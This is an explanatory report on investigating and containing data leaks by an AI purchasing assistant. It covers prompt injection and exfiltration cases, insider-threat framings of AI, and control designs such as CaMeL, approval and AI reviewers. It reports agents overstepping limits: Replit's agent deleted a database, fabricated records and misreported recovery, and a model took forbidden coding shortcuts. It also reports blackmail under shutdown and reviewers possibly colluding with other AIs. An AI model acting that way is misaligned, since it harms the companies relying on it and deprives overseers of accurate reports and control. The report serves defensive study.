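AI Investigations advises against asking the assistant early on why it sent the file, because the answer would contaminate the record and people's memories of the event. It treats such answers as "artifacts, not testimony". An agent's account can be false, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion.

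Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the transcript of its attack on the real internet. The answers depended on the wording, and "What's going on?" often produced a different account from a direct question about the internet connection. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across all cases where the model had admitted that harm was possible, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when challenged and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

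The reasoning that a model writes while it works is more useful, though it can also mislead. Aditya and Gerson, two AI safety researchers, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a letter to investors, and gave it documents showing that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to the letter and cited many reasons at once. Removing the ethical content reduced the warnings more than any other single change, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Gruber and Hilgert add that some developers hide the full reasoning and show only a summary.

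An investigator can still use written reasoning to form hypotheses and then test them. In the matching-service case, the working note about the ban doesn't show whether the assistant misunderstood the rule or disregarded it. The public record of EchoLeak is similarly incomplete. Ezell and colleagues write that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

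### Running the task again

A rerun can test an explanation without relying on what the assistant says about itself. The team restores the input as it stood just before the leak, replaces the real mail tool with a simulated one, and runs the model from that point many times. The team then removes the suspect white text and repeats the runs. If the assistant sends the file in 60 of 100 runs with the white text and 2 of 100 without it, the white text was almost certainly part of the cause. If the figures are 60 and 58, the team should look for another cause.

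Researchers have automated parts of this. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a tool that traces a harmful action back to the text that induced it. Attacks mostly stopped working after removal of the text the tool identified. The method in *Poisoned into Action* (2026) leaves out one low-trust source at a time and checks whether the agent's decision changes.

A single rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to an identical request. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically even when they held constant everything they could control. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a text file. They trace the variation to random choices in the model, small differences in the assembled input, and outside services that change over time. Even if an assistant leaks the file in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰)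 that 20 reruns will show no leak.

The team can also draw the wrong conclusion if it removes too much. If it deletes the whole email, including the visible question about an unpaid invoice, the leaks may stop only because the assistant no longer has any reason to open the supplier file. Deleting just the white paragraph is a cleaner test. Even then, a rerun identifies what triggered the leak, but it doesn't show who meant harm. An assistant with a habit of closing queries by any means could leak data when an honest supplier pleads for an answer by morning, and removing that plea would also stop the leak.

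One cause can also mask the effect of another. In Aditya and Gerson's experiment, removing the ethical content reduced the share of runs with a warning from 65% to 35%, and only removing several factors together brought it down to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but had a small effect once other factors were gone, so a team that tested the country alone would have wrongly ruled it out.

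To test for a habit, investigators can predict how the assistant would respond to a change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of investigation, describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, another open model. The researchers gave it a small programming task that required fixing many existing errors to finish properly, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 13% of runs. If the model was avoiding effort, fewer errors should have led to fewer shortcuts, and they did. The model could also hide what it had done by choosing a narrower review, but it was no more likely to choose one after cheating. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew its developer would disapprove. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can look up a model's true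 motive.

The manufacturer could lengthen the backlog of payment queries in its simulation. If the leaks become more frequent as the backlog grows, and stop when the assistant is allowed to leave queries open, a habit of closing queries becomes a much better explanation for the leaks.

### When the search finds nothing

The manufacturer's investigators might search the input, the notes and the requests, and find neither a foreign instruction nor a user's request for the file. That would not be enough to conclude that the assistant acted on its own initiative, as the attack tree shows.

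Given that the file has left, the tree's three causes have starting probabilities of about 77, 19 and 4%. The team then needs to estimate how likely the search is to find nothing under each cause. It might miss an injected instruction that was on a web page nobody logged, or a request that a dishonest employee deleted. If the assistant acted on its own initiative, the search should nearly always find nothing, though it may occasionally turn up a harmless sentence that looks like an instruction. The figures in the middle column are invented.

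| Cause | Share before the search | Chance of finding nothing if this was the cause | Share after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's injected instructions | 77% | 0.1 | 63% |
| User who means harm | 19% | 0.05 | 8% |
| Assistant's own initiative | 4% | 0.9 | 29% |

The team gets the last column by multiplying each starting share by the chance beside it, which gives about 0.077, 0.010 and 0.035, and then dividing each result by the sum of all three.

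The probability that the assistant acted on its own initiative has risen about sevenfold, to 29%, but injection is still more than twice as likely. Injection started out 20 times as likely, and a search that finds no sign of it is only nine times as likely if the assistant acted on its own initiative. Failing to find evidence of an attack therefore doesn't prove misalignment. The 29% is also too high if the team has left out other explanations, such as an honest misunderstanding.

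An empty search is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough. If the logs were so complete that only 1% of injections would escape notice, the shares would be about 15, 19 and 67%. If the company had kept no logs, an empty search would be equally likely under every cause, so the shares would stay at 77, 19 and 4%.

Reruns can supply positive evidence that the assistant acted on its own initiative, which an empty search does not. Suppose the team removes all outside text and stored notes from the input, and the assistant still often sends the file to an outside service to clear its backlog. If that result has a probability of 0.8 under own initiative and 0.05 under each of the other two causes, the share for own initiative rises from 29% to about 86%, while the other two fall from 63% and 8% to about 12% and 2%.

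### What to repair

If an outsider deceived the assistant, the company removes the hostile text wherever it is stored, including the assistant's notes and other mailboxes, and replaces any credentials the attacker may have seen. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has sample playbooks for attacks of this kind, including prompt injection and poisoned training data.

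If the user meant harm, the company checks that nobody else was using the account and then suspends that person's access. Honest colleagues can go back to using the assistant. A developer can act against malicious customers in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the developer disrupted malicious operations, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

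If the cause was a habit from training, neither repair would help. The company has to restrict that version of the model everywhere it runs, including any copy that checks outgoing mail, and give the developer the evidence it needs to change the training. This is the most disruptive response because even departments that have had no incident lose some of their assistant's abilities.

With probabilities of 63, 8 and 29%, the manufacturer shouldn't act only on the most likely cause. It can clear the notes and replace the credentials at once, because doing so takes little effort. A 29% chance of a shared habit is enough reason to block every copy of the model from sending out whole files until the reruns are finished. An 8% chance is a poor reason to suspend an employee, but it does justify checking whether anyone deleted a request. Microsoft advises teams to design their responses in advance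 and to separate those that software can carry out automatically, such as revoking access, from those that need human judgement.

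## Is "untrusted insider" one label that fits all three roles?

After a file leaks, the manufacturer cuts off the assistant's access before anyone knows the cause. It could also plan in advance for an assistant that has legitimate access and might do harm for any reason. Security teams already think about staff this way. They use the term "insider threat" for the risk from people who already have access, whether those people are careless, malicious or under someone else's control. In 2026 both Google DeepMind and Microsoft applied the idea to AI agents. If the idea fits well enough, a team could plan for one untrusted insider instead of a victim, a tool and an adversary.

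### Careless, deceived and corrupt staff

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. The threat is that the insider will use this access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers a wide range of conduct.

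| CISA's category | What it includes | Closest case for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Mistyping an address and sending a document to a competitor, or opening an infected attachment | The Harlow mix-up and the white text |
| Negligent | Knowing the security rules and ignoring them | The matching service |
| Intentional | Leaking information for gain or out of a grievance | An assistant that leaks the file to discredit a manager |
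| Collusive | Helping an outside criminal with fraud or theft | The employee with a buyer |
| Third-party | Contractors and vendors who have some access | The developer of the model |

The negligent category fits the matching service well, since the assistant had mentioned the ban in its working notes before it sent the file. The other rows fit less well. CISA groups an employee who opens an infected attachment with one who mistypes an address, although only the first mistake involves a criminal. In the collusive row, the employee is the insider and the assistant is the tool, a role for which CISA has no category.

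CISA can group such different people because they look alike to whoever is watching. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth of the security company SailPoint points out that malice is hard to tell from a mistake or a compromised account when the credentials are legitimate. The same problem arises with the manufacturer's mail log. But people who manage human insiders still distinguish between the categories when they choose a remedy. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an academic overview, suggests better training or procedures for honest mistakes, and improved worker engagement for negligence.

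### From "person" to "entity"

CISA wrote its definition for people. In September 2026, it revised its main insider threat guide for the first time since 2020, adding material on criminals' use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide* notes that the new material doesn't assess AI's broader role in insider incidents.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm, and propose replacing "person" with "entity" so that the definition covers AI. They also suggest describing every insider by a set of variables, including how deliberate the harmful act is and how far an outside party directs it. These two variables separate the white text case, where an outsider directs an unwitting assistant, from the matching service case, where no outsider is involved.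 They work less well for the case of the employee with a buyer, because the assistant is following instructions, but they come from inside the company.

Insiders also differ in when they become harmful. Most known human insiders become harmful after they join, and deliberate infiltrators are less common. A model that learned harmful behaviour in training had it before the company installed it. Screening before installation should therefore matter more for a model than screening before hiring does for an employee.

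*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for a single label. It is a memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. It argues that a model with privileged access, able to act against its organisation's wishes, poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's. Most of the US government's insider definitions refer to a person or personnel, so its insider programmes may not cover a model on a classified network. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and specify which behaviour would lead a model to lose its access. Their proposal doesn't depend on proof that models are hostile. They include mistakes among the risks, and concede that bad behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over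 to real use.

There is some evidence that borrowing from insider practice helps a team notice what it has missed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison between British guidance on human insiders and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case's writers assumed that the AI was misaligned and argued that monitoring and controls would deal with the consequences. They concentrated on the adversary role and did not consider an AI that gives another malign actor access to the company's systems or has a malign influence on employees. The comparison revealed the omission because the guidance covers outsiders who recruit and manipulate staff. This is only one safety case, but other teams that begin with misalignment could easily make the same omission.

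### What Google DeepMind and Microsoft mean by an insider

Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap is a plan for AI control, or limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. As a precaution, the company assumes that a highly capable agent may not share its goals, and treats the agent like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. To list what such an agent might do, DeepMind adapted ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of human attackers' tactics and techniques. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that the list has three broad categories: loss of control, sabotage of work, and direct harm.

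DeepMind adopted this assumption even though most of the events it had flagged in a million tasks were not adversarial. It also uses "insider" more narrowly than CISA does, mainly for the adversary role. Shah and Flynn describe resistance to prompt injection as one of the traditional safeguards that the roadmap builds on, and treating agents as potentially misaligned as an additional layer.

Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (November 2025) warned that some agents might become double agents, but still advised organisations to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". Eleven months later, Microsoft's chief executive was more cautious. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that engineers could trace a conventional program's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. A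 company therefore can't establish whether to trust a model by inspecting it, and he doesn't think a provider's assurances relieve the company of responsibility. He concludes that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", by keeping the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model.

Nadella explicitly sets alignment aside and recommends treating models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it isn't malicious. His reasons fit error and the victim role, while DeepMind's fit the adversary role. Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, has given a reason closer to DeepMind's, which also fits the assistant that closes queries by any means. *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (Neely, 2026) reports that Gallot wrote that frontier models can't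 be trusted because their training teaches them to complete tasks and not to exercise organisational judgement.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "agentic insider threat" more strictly than either company, limiting it to misalignment that arises in training, with no outside adversary. The survey says no test before deployment can detect such an agent, because by definition it behaves correctly under evaluation. That claim applies only to agents that meet the definition. Tests did reveal reckless behaviour in Mythos 5, so a company shouldn't take the claim as a reason to skip testing.

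Two companies can therefore both say they treat agents as insiders while preparing for different events. None of these accounts covers users who mean harm.

### Traitors among the generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave computer scientists a rigorous way to deal with failures while ignoring their cause. It studies computers that must agree on something although some of them are faulty. The paper compares them to generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat. Some of the generals are traitors, who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat.

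A traitor stands for any faulty component, whether the fault comes from a broken chip, a programming error or sabotage. The proofs hold whatever the cause, because they assume a traitor can do anything, even at the worst possible moment. Engineers now call such a failure a Byzantine fault. Among computing concepts that come with mathematical guarantees, it is the closest to an untrusted insider.

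With ordinary messages, the guarantee holds only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so it takes four generals to cope with one traitor. Suppose there are only a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. A third lieutenant would supply another report, and the majority would settle it. The proof for ordinary messages also assumes that messages arrive intact, that the recipient knows who sent each one, and that a missing message can be detected. If the generals can sign messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are.

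The purchasing assistant meets few of these conditions. It works alone, so no loyal majority can overrule it. The manufacturer could run four copies and require three to approve each outgoing message, which would help if one copy went wrong at random. But all four would read the same white text and share habits from training, so they could all become traitors at once.

Nadella recommends using more than one model for important outcomes. This should help against a habit that comes from one developer's training. It would help less against prompt injection, since Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that transferred well between models. Within a single model, even the condition about senders fails, because the model can't reliably identify who wrote each sentence in its input.

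The guarantee also concerns only agreement: it ensures that the loyal generals follow the same plan, but doesn't limit what a traitor does with the troops he already commands. Similarly, an assistant that can read the supplier file and send mail can leak the file without anyone's agreement. A team can safely ignore why an assistant misbehaves only where something outside the assistant limits what it can do.

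### A deletion without an attacker

OWASP makes a more practical case for merging, based on the 2025 database deletion at Replit. Help Net Security reports that the coding assistant had explicit instructions to change nothing, but it deleted the production database, fabricated thousands of records, and falsely reported that the deletion could not be rolled back. No attacker was involved, but one using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions. OWASP concludes that containing the safety failure and closing the security gap are the same job, and that organisations should not give them to separate teams when an agent acts autonomously on live data.

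This argument is convincing for the deletion, because an assistant without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether it is confused, deceived or determined. It applies to less of what happened afterwards. Removing that permission would not have stopped the assistant from inventing records or wrongly reporting that the data couldn't be recovered, and a team that believed the report might have given up on recovery.

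Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, goes further and argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, the manufacturer had a problem before it bought an assistant, because too many people could get at its bank details. This is partly right, since an employee who could always export the file gains little from having an assistant do it. But a script with the same access to the file and the mailbox would never have found a matching service and sent it the data. The assistant used the access it inherited from the company in this way because of a habit it learned in training.

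It is also unclear whose access an assistant should inherit. Some companies give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. Flynn, who leads security at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that this can quickly stop working, because it becomes hard to say whom an agent works for, and one agent may do tasks that belong to several jobs. If forty clerks share the purchasing assistant and it inherits access to everything any of them is allowed to see, it will have more access than any one of them.

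### Vetting, deterring and prosecuting

Shah told Kahn that DeepMind borrows a good deal from the methods companies use against malicious employees, but added that "AI is systematically different from humans". A company can't check a model's references or criminal record, but it can put the same model through thousands of invented temptations, which no employee would tolerate, and record everything the assistant reads and writes at work. However, the test results apply only to the version tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

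Judging a model's character is harder. Martin and Mercer list four things that make a person trustworthy: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI, but benign intentions are less clear-cut. This is a problem for the insider label, because malicious and careless insiders differ largely in their intentions. The familiar motives don't apply to a model either. The malicious insiders CISA describes want personal gain or revenge for a grievance, so a manager can look out for resentment after a missed promotion, but a model's habit of closing queries gives no such warning.

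Deterrence depends on what a person stands to lose. The prospect of dismissal or prison may deter a clerk who is thinking about selling the supplier file. The manufacturer can withdraw an assistant, but it has little reason to expect that threatening to do so would improve the assistant's behaviour. The contrived scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which models facing a shutdown resorted to blackmail, suggests that such threats can backfire. A court can punish the employee with a buyer and, if the police find them, the people behind the white text. In the matching service case, it could at most hold a company or its staff responsible for negligence, which would not deter the assistant.

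Human insider programmes also rely on people having time to notice things and talk to one another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents inside a company as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. They have an employee's broad access, but can act on a scale that might overwhelm labour-intensive security methods. If the assistant emails four hundred suppliers in a minute, a colleague has no chance to ask whether something is wrong.

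### One leaf or three

In the attack tree, the manufacturer could replace the three causes with a single leaf, "the insider attempts to send the file", with their combined probability of 0.248 a year. The tree would still give the right risk of losing the file, and would still show that a better check on outgoing mail or narrower access to the file reduces it. A team that only has to decide how much the assistant may access can therefore use the label safely, without debating the assistant's motives.

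The single leaf would not help the team decide which defences to add. Better resistance to injection affects only the 0.20, and requiring a second person's approval for exports is aimed mainly at the 0.05. The team also could not record that a copy of the assistant is much worse at catching one cause than another, or that a deliberate adversary could wait for the check to be switched off. After a leak, the team would not know what to fix.

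The tree leaves out harm to outsiders, because CISA defines insider threat as harm to the insider's own organisation. If the manufacturer's management tells the assistant to send suppliers false payment confirmations, an assistant that obeys is acting as a loyal insider. An untrusted-insider policy doesn't protect the suppliers in this case, because it only protects the organisation from its assistant.

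### Who answers for the insider?

Some critics suspect that the label also shifts blame onto customers. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) complains that the biggest seller of workplace AI has told customers to treat the product as a potential insider threat, and that buyers now bear the cost and liability. Neely adds that Microsoft sells tools for monitoring agents, so it profits from the fear its warning creates. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, does present new Microsoft security products alongside the warning. Neely still takes the warning seriously, because companies rarely criticise systems they have invested billions in unless they believe the criticism.

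A commercial motive doesn't make the advice wrong. The manufacturer decides what its assistant can reach, and would be careless to hand that decision to a supplier. Nadella also says the industry should promptly tell the people affected when these systems fail, including technical details that change how agents behave.

The comparison with staff can still mislead, because employees have no equivalent of a model's developer. The developer chose the training that produced the model's habits, sold the model to many customers and is usually the only party able to correct it. CISA's third-party category is relevant because it covers vendors and also flaws in systems that expose an organisation's resources. If the assistant learned to close queries regardless of the consequences, the manufacturer has both a careless insider and a defective product. Restricting the assistant protects one purchasing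 department, but the developer's other customers are still using a version with the same habit.

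## Which safeguards hold in all three roles, and which conflict?

Until the developer corrects the model, the manufacturer has to protect itself, and each of its safeguards depends on an assumption. If a clerk must approve every outgoing email, the company has to trust the clerk, just as it has to trust the model if it expects the assistant to refuse suspicious requests. A filter for hidden instructions works only if hostile text is recognisable.

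A team can therefore ask whether a safeguard works only if the model, the user or the incoming text is trustworthy. The company can't trust the incoming text in the white text case, the user in the case of the employee with a buyer, or the model in the matching service case.

| Safeguard | Relies on | Victim role | Tool role | Adversary role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Whoever sets the permissions | Limits what hidden text can reach | Helps mainly where the assistant can do more than its user | Limits the damage from an unwanted habit |
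| Sandboxing | A sandbox with no way out | Keeps an injected script off the network | Does the same for a user's script, but not for email | Holds until the model finds a flaw |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | An accurate list of permitted destinations | Block the false auditor | Block the private address, but not fraudulent letters to permitted ones | Block the matching service |
| Human approval | An honest, attentive approver | Works if the approver notices the address | Fails if users approve their own requests | Works if the approver sees the real action and not just the assistant's summary |
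| Refusal training | The model | Catches some attacks | Can protect outsiders too, if the model sees through the pretext | Unreliable, because training also produced the habit |
| Checks on users | Accurate information about people | No effect, since the user is honest | Keep out known offenders, but not a trusted employee | No effect |
| Review by another AI | The reviewing model | Works unless the same text fools the reviewer | Works if the reviewer judges the request itself | Weak if the reviewer shares the habit |
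| Logging | Records the assistant can't edit | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards and may deter the user | Helps afterwards |
| Shutdown | Whoever controls the switch | Stops further losses | Stops further losses if the user can't prevent it | Works if the model can't resist or leave jobs running |

Permissions, sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic hold up best across the three roles, because ordinary software enforces them without judging why the assistant made a request. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls deterministic and contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as classifiers that flag likely attacks, which only lower the attacker's success rate. But deterministic controls can still fail. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through flaws in the one service their test environment let them use.

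Least privilege is also harder to apply to an assistant than to a program with one job. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend matching an agent's permissions to its current task so that, for example, an agent helping with creative writing can't delete files. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, doubts that this will work well, because the only way he can see to do it is to have another AI adjust the permissions, and a prompt injection could influence that AI too.

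### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he argues that an attacker needs all three to steal data through an assistant, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. He doesn't trust filters to do the same job, because a product that catches 95% of attacks still misses some, and an attacker can keep trying.

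The manufacturer could stop the white-text attack by removing any one of three things: the assistant's exposure to untrusted mail, its access to the supplier file, or its ability to send the file out. Removing either of the last two would also stop the leak in the other two roles. Keeping untrusted mail away from the assistant would not, because neither the employee with a buyer nor an assistant with a habit of closing queries needs a hostile email to leak the file.

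The ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. The mode doesn't keep hostile text away from the model, so an injection can still distort an answer.

Lists of permitted destinations have often had gaps. By default, Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account there.

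Another gap was in Claude's web-reading tool, which could open only links from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions to follow them to find the user's profile. Claude spelled out the user's name one link at a time, and the site recorded it. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

The purchasing assistant would have a similar problem if a fraudster were already an approved supplier. The company's list would have to specify which addresses are allowed and what may go to each one.

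### Two out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers attacks in which no data leaves the company, such as an email that makes the purchasing assistant replace a supplier's account number.

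The manufacturer could comply in several ways, which differ in how much they help outside the victim role.

| What the company restricts | White text | Employee with a buyer | Matching service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from unknown senders | Stops it, unless someone has taken over a known supplier's mailbox | No effect | No effect |
| Access to the supplier file | Stops the leak | Stops an export through the assistant | Stops the leak |
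| Sending mail without approval | Stops the leak if the approver notices | Works only if someone else approves | Stops the leak if the approver notices |

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems with few human interruptions, because the company filters what the agent reads by author. This design is reasonable if injection is the only concern, but the agent could still do serious damage if a dishonest programmer used it or if its model acted recklessly on its own. Meta acknowledges that following the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or the help it may give attackers.

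The rule is also awkward for ordinary purchasing work. To answer a supplier who asks when an invoice will be paid, the assistant has to read outside mail, look up a private record and send a reply. Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could do research on the internet and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The purchasing assistant can't do this because its last step is to send the reply. In practice, the company would need either approval or strict limits on recipients.

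### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an assistant use all three abilities in one task but controls how they combine. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to this proposal.

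Suppose an employee types, "Reply to Harlow's latest email with the payment date for the invoice it mentions." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only that sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the invoice number, looks up the payment date and sends it to Harlow.
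2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email, including any white text, and returns an invoice number.
3. The interpreter records that the number came from an outside email, and carries this label over to anything derived from it.
4. Before the reply goes out, the interpreter checks the company's rules. One might be that payment details can go only to the supplier they concern.

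The white text can't add a step that exports the supplier file, because the privileged model finished the program before any model read the email. It might still make the quarantined model return the wrong invoice number. In the DeepMind paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address is in some meeting notes, and an attacker's text in the notes changes the address. Willison's original design would not have detected this. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, which a language model can't do reliably, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

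The main weakness is that some tasks are impossible to plan in advance. When an employee says "go through this morning's mail and deal with it", the emails determine what the assistant has to do. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, lets the planning model read outside text but restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

### What the newer tests found

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on office work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem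 to cope better with planning without seeing the data, but the loss is still considerable.

The researchers also found that a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another even when each agent follows CaMeL correctly. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email.

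Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data through separate channels. They then ran 949 attack cases per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

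An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect this way, since it normally looks at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model plan for every likely situation in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer an agent between planned branches. For instance, if the plan included closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to a hostile site.

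The design also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because it writes longer programs.

### CaMeL with a dishonest user or planner

Designs like CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states. If the employee with a buyer asks for an export, the privileged model will write a correct program to carry it out. Keeping the plan separate from outside text doesn't prevent this, because the harmful instruction comes from the user.

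The interpreter's rules can still help. A rule that a supplier's bank details may go only to that supplier would block the export no matter who asked for it, as long as the employee can't change the rule. A company should therefore not let the assistant's users write these rules.

Similarly, a planning model that tends to close queries could write a program that sends the file to a matching service, and the interpreter would block it under the same rule. The company can also inspect the whole program before anything runs, which isn't possible when an assistant chooses each step as it goes. But if the planner leaves out a step, such as passing on a supplier's fraud warning, the interpreter may have no rule to apply.

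The test results above don't show how well the rules work, because Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. both switched the rules off to test the separation alone.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up, point out two further gaps. CaMeL trusts everything in the user's message, so a clerk who pastes in a dishonest supplier's letter would expose the privileged model to it. CaMeL also doesn't check what the assistant tells the user. A summary could repeat the letter's request to send a file to an outside address, and the clerk might send it.

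CaMeL can make it harder for the assistant to refuse a fraudulent task, because a planner that sees only "send the attached notice to these customers" has much less evidence of fraud than a model that reads the letters, which may notice it from their contents.

### Approving without reading

Human approval is the usual safeguard when software can't decide whether an action is safe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

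Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester got a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated reviewer that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers would, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Even so, the drop during a session is hard to dismiss. It means that adding approval requests for minor actions can make approval less effective for dangerous ones. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the commands.

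Companies can reduce the number of approval requests. Google's agent guidance, as Willison describes it, includes a policy that allows small purchases, requires confirmation between $100 and $500, and blocks anything larger. Kolluri and colleagues used labels on data to decide when a person was needed. With one model, their agent, which planned around the rules, finished 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

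The agent can also ask a person to approve a document once, rather than each action based on it. An email containing ten legitimate tasks then needs one approval instead of ten. But a clerk may approve an email without seeing hidden white text in it, so the approval screen has to show everything the model will read.

None of this helps if the employee with a buyer can approve the export, so the company needs to know who made the request and get approval from someone else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

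### One model checking another

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can check every message, including those a busy clerk would approve without checking, but how much it helps depends on what it checks. Anthropic's auto mode checks, among other things, whether an action matches what the user wants. This is useful against injection and against an assistant that oversteps, but an employee who plans to sell the exported data does want the export, so the action would pass that check. Anthropic also lets companies set rules that the reviewer enforces even when a user asks for an exception, and these are more useful against dishonest staff.

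A reviewer built on the same model may share the assistant's flaws, which is a reason to use one from another developer. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that one model may protect another. Even a reviewer from another developer could detect a violation and not report it.

The manufacturer can test for this by planting known violations in the outgoing mail, some apparently from another AI and some apparently from a clerk. If the reviewer reports the AI's violations less often, the manufacturer shouldn't rely on it to catch an assistant acting as an adversary. The reviewer might still be a good filter for hostile emails.

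### Obedience and refusal

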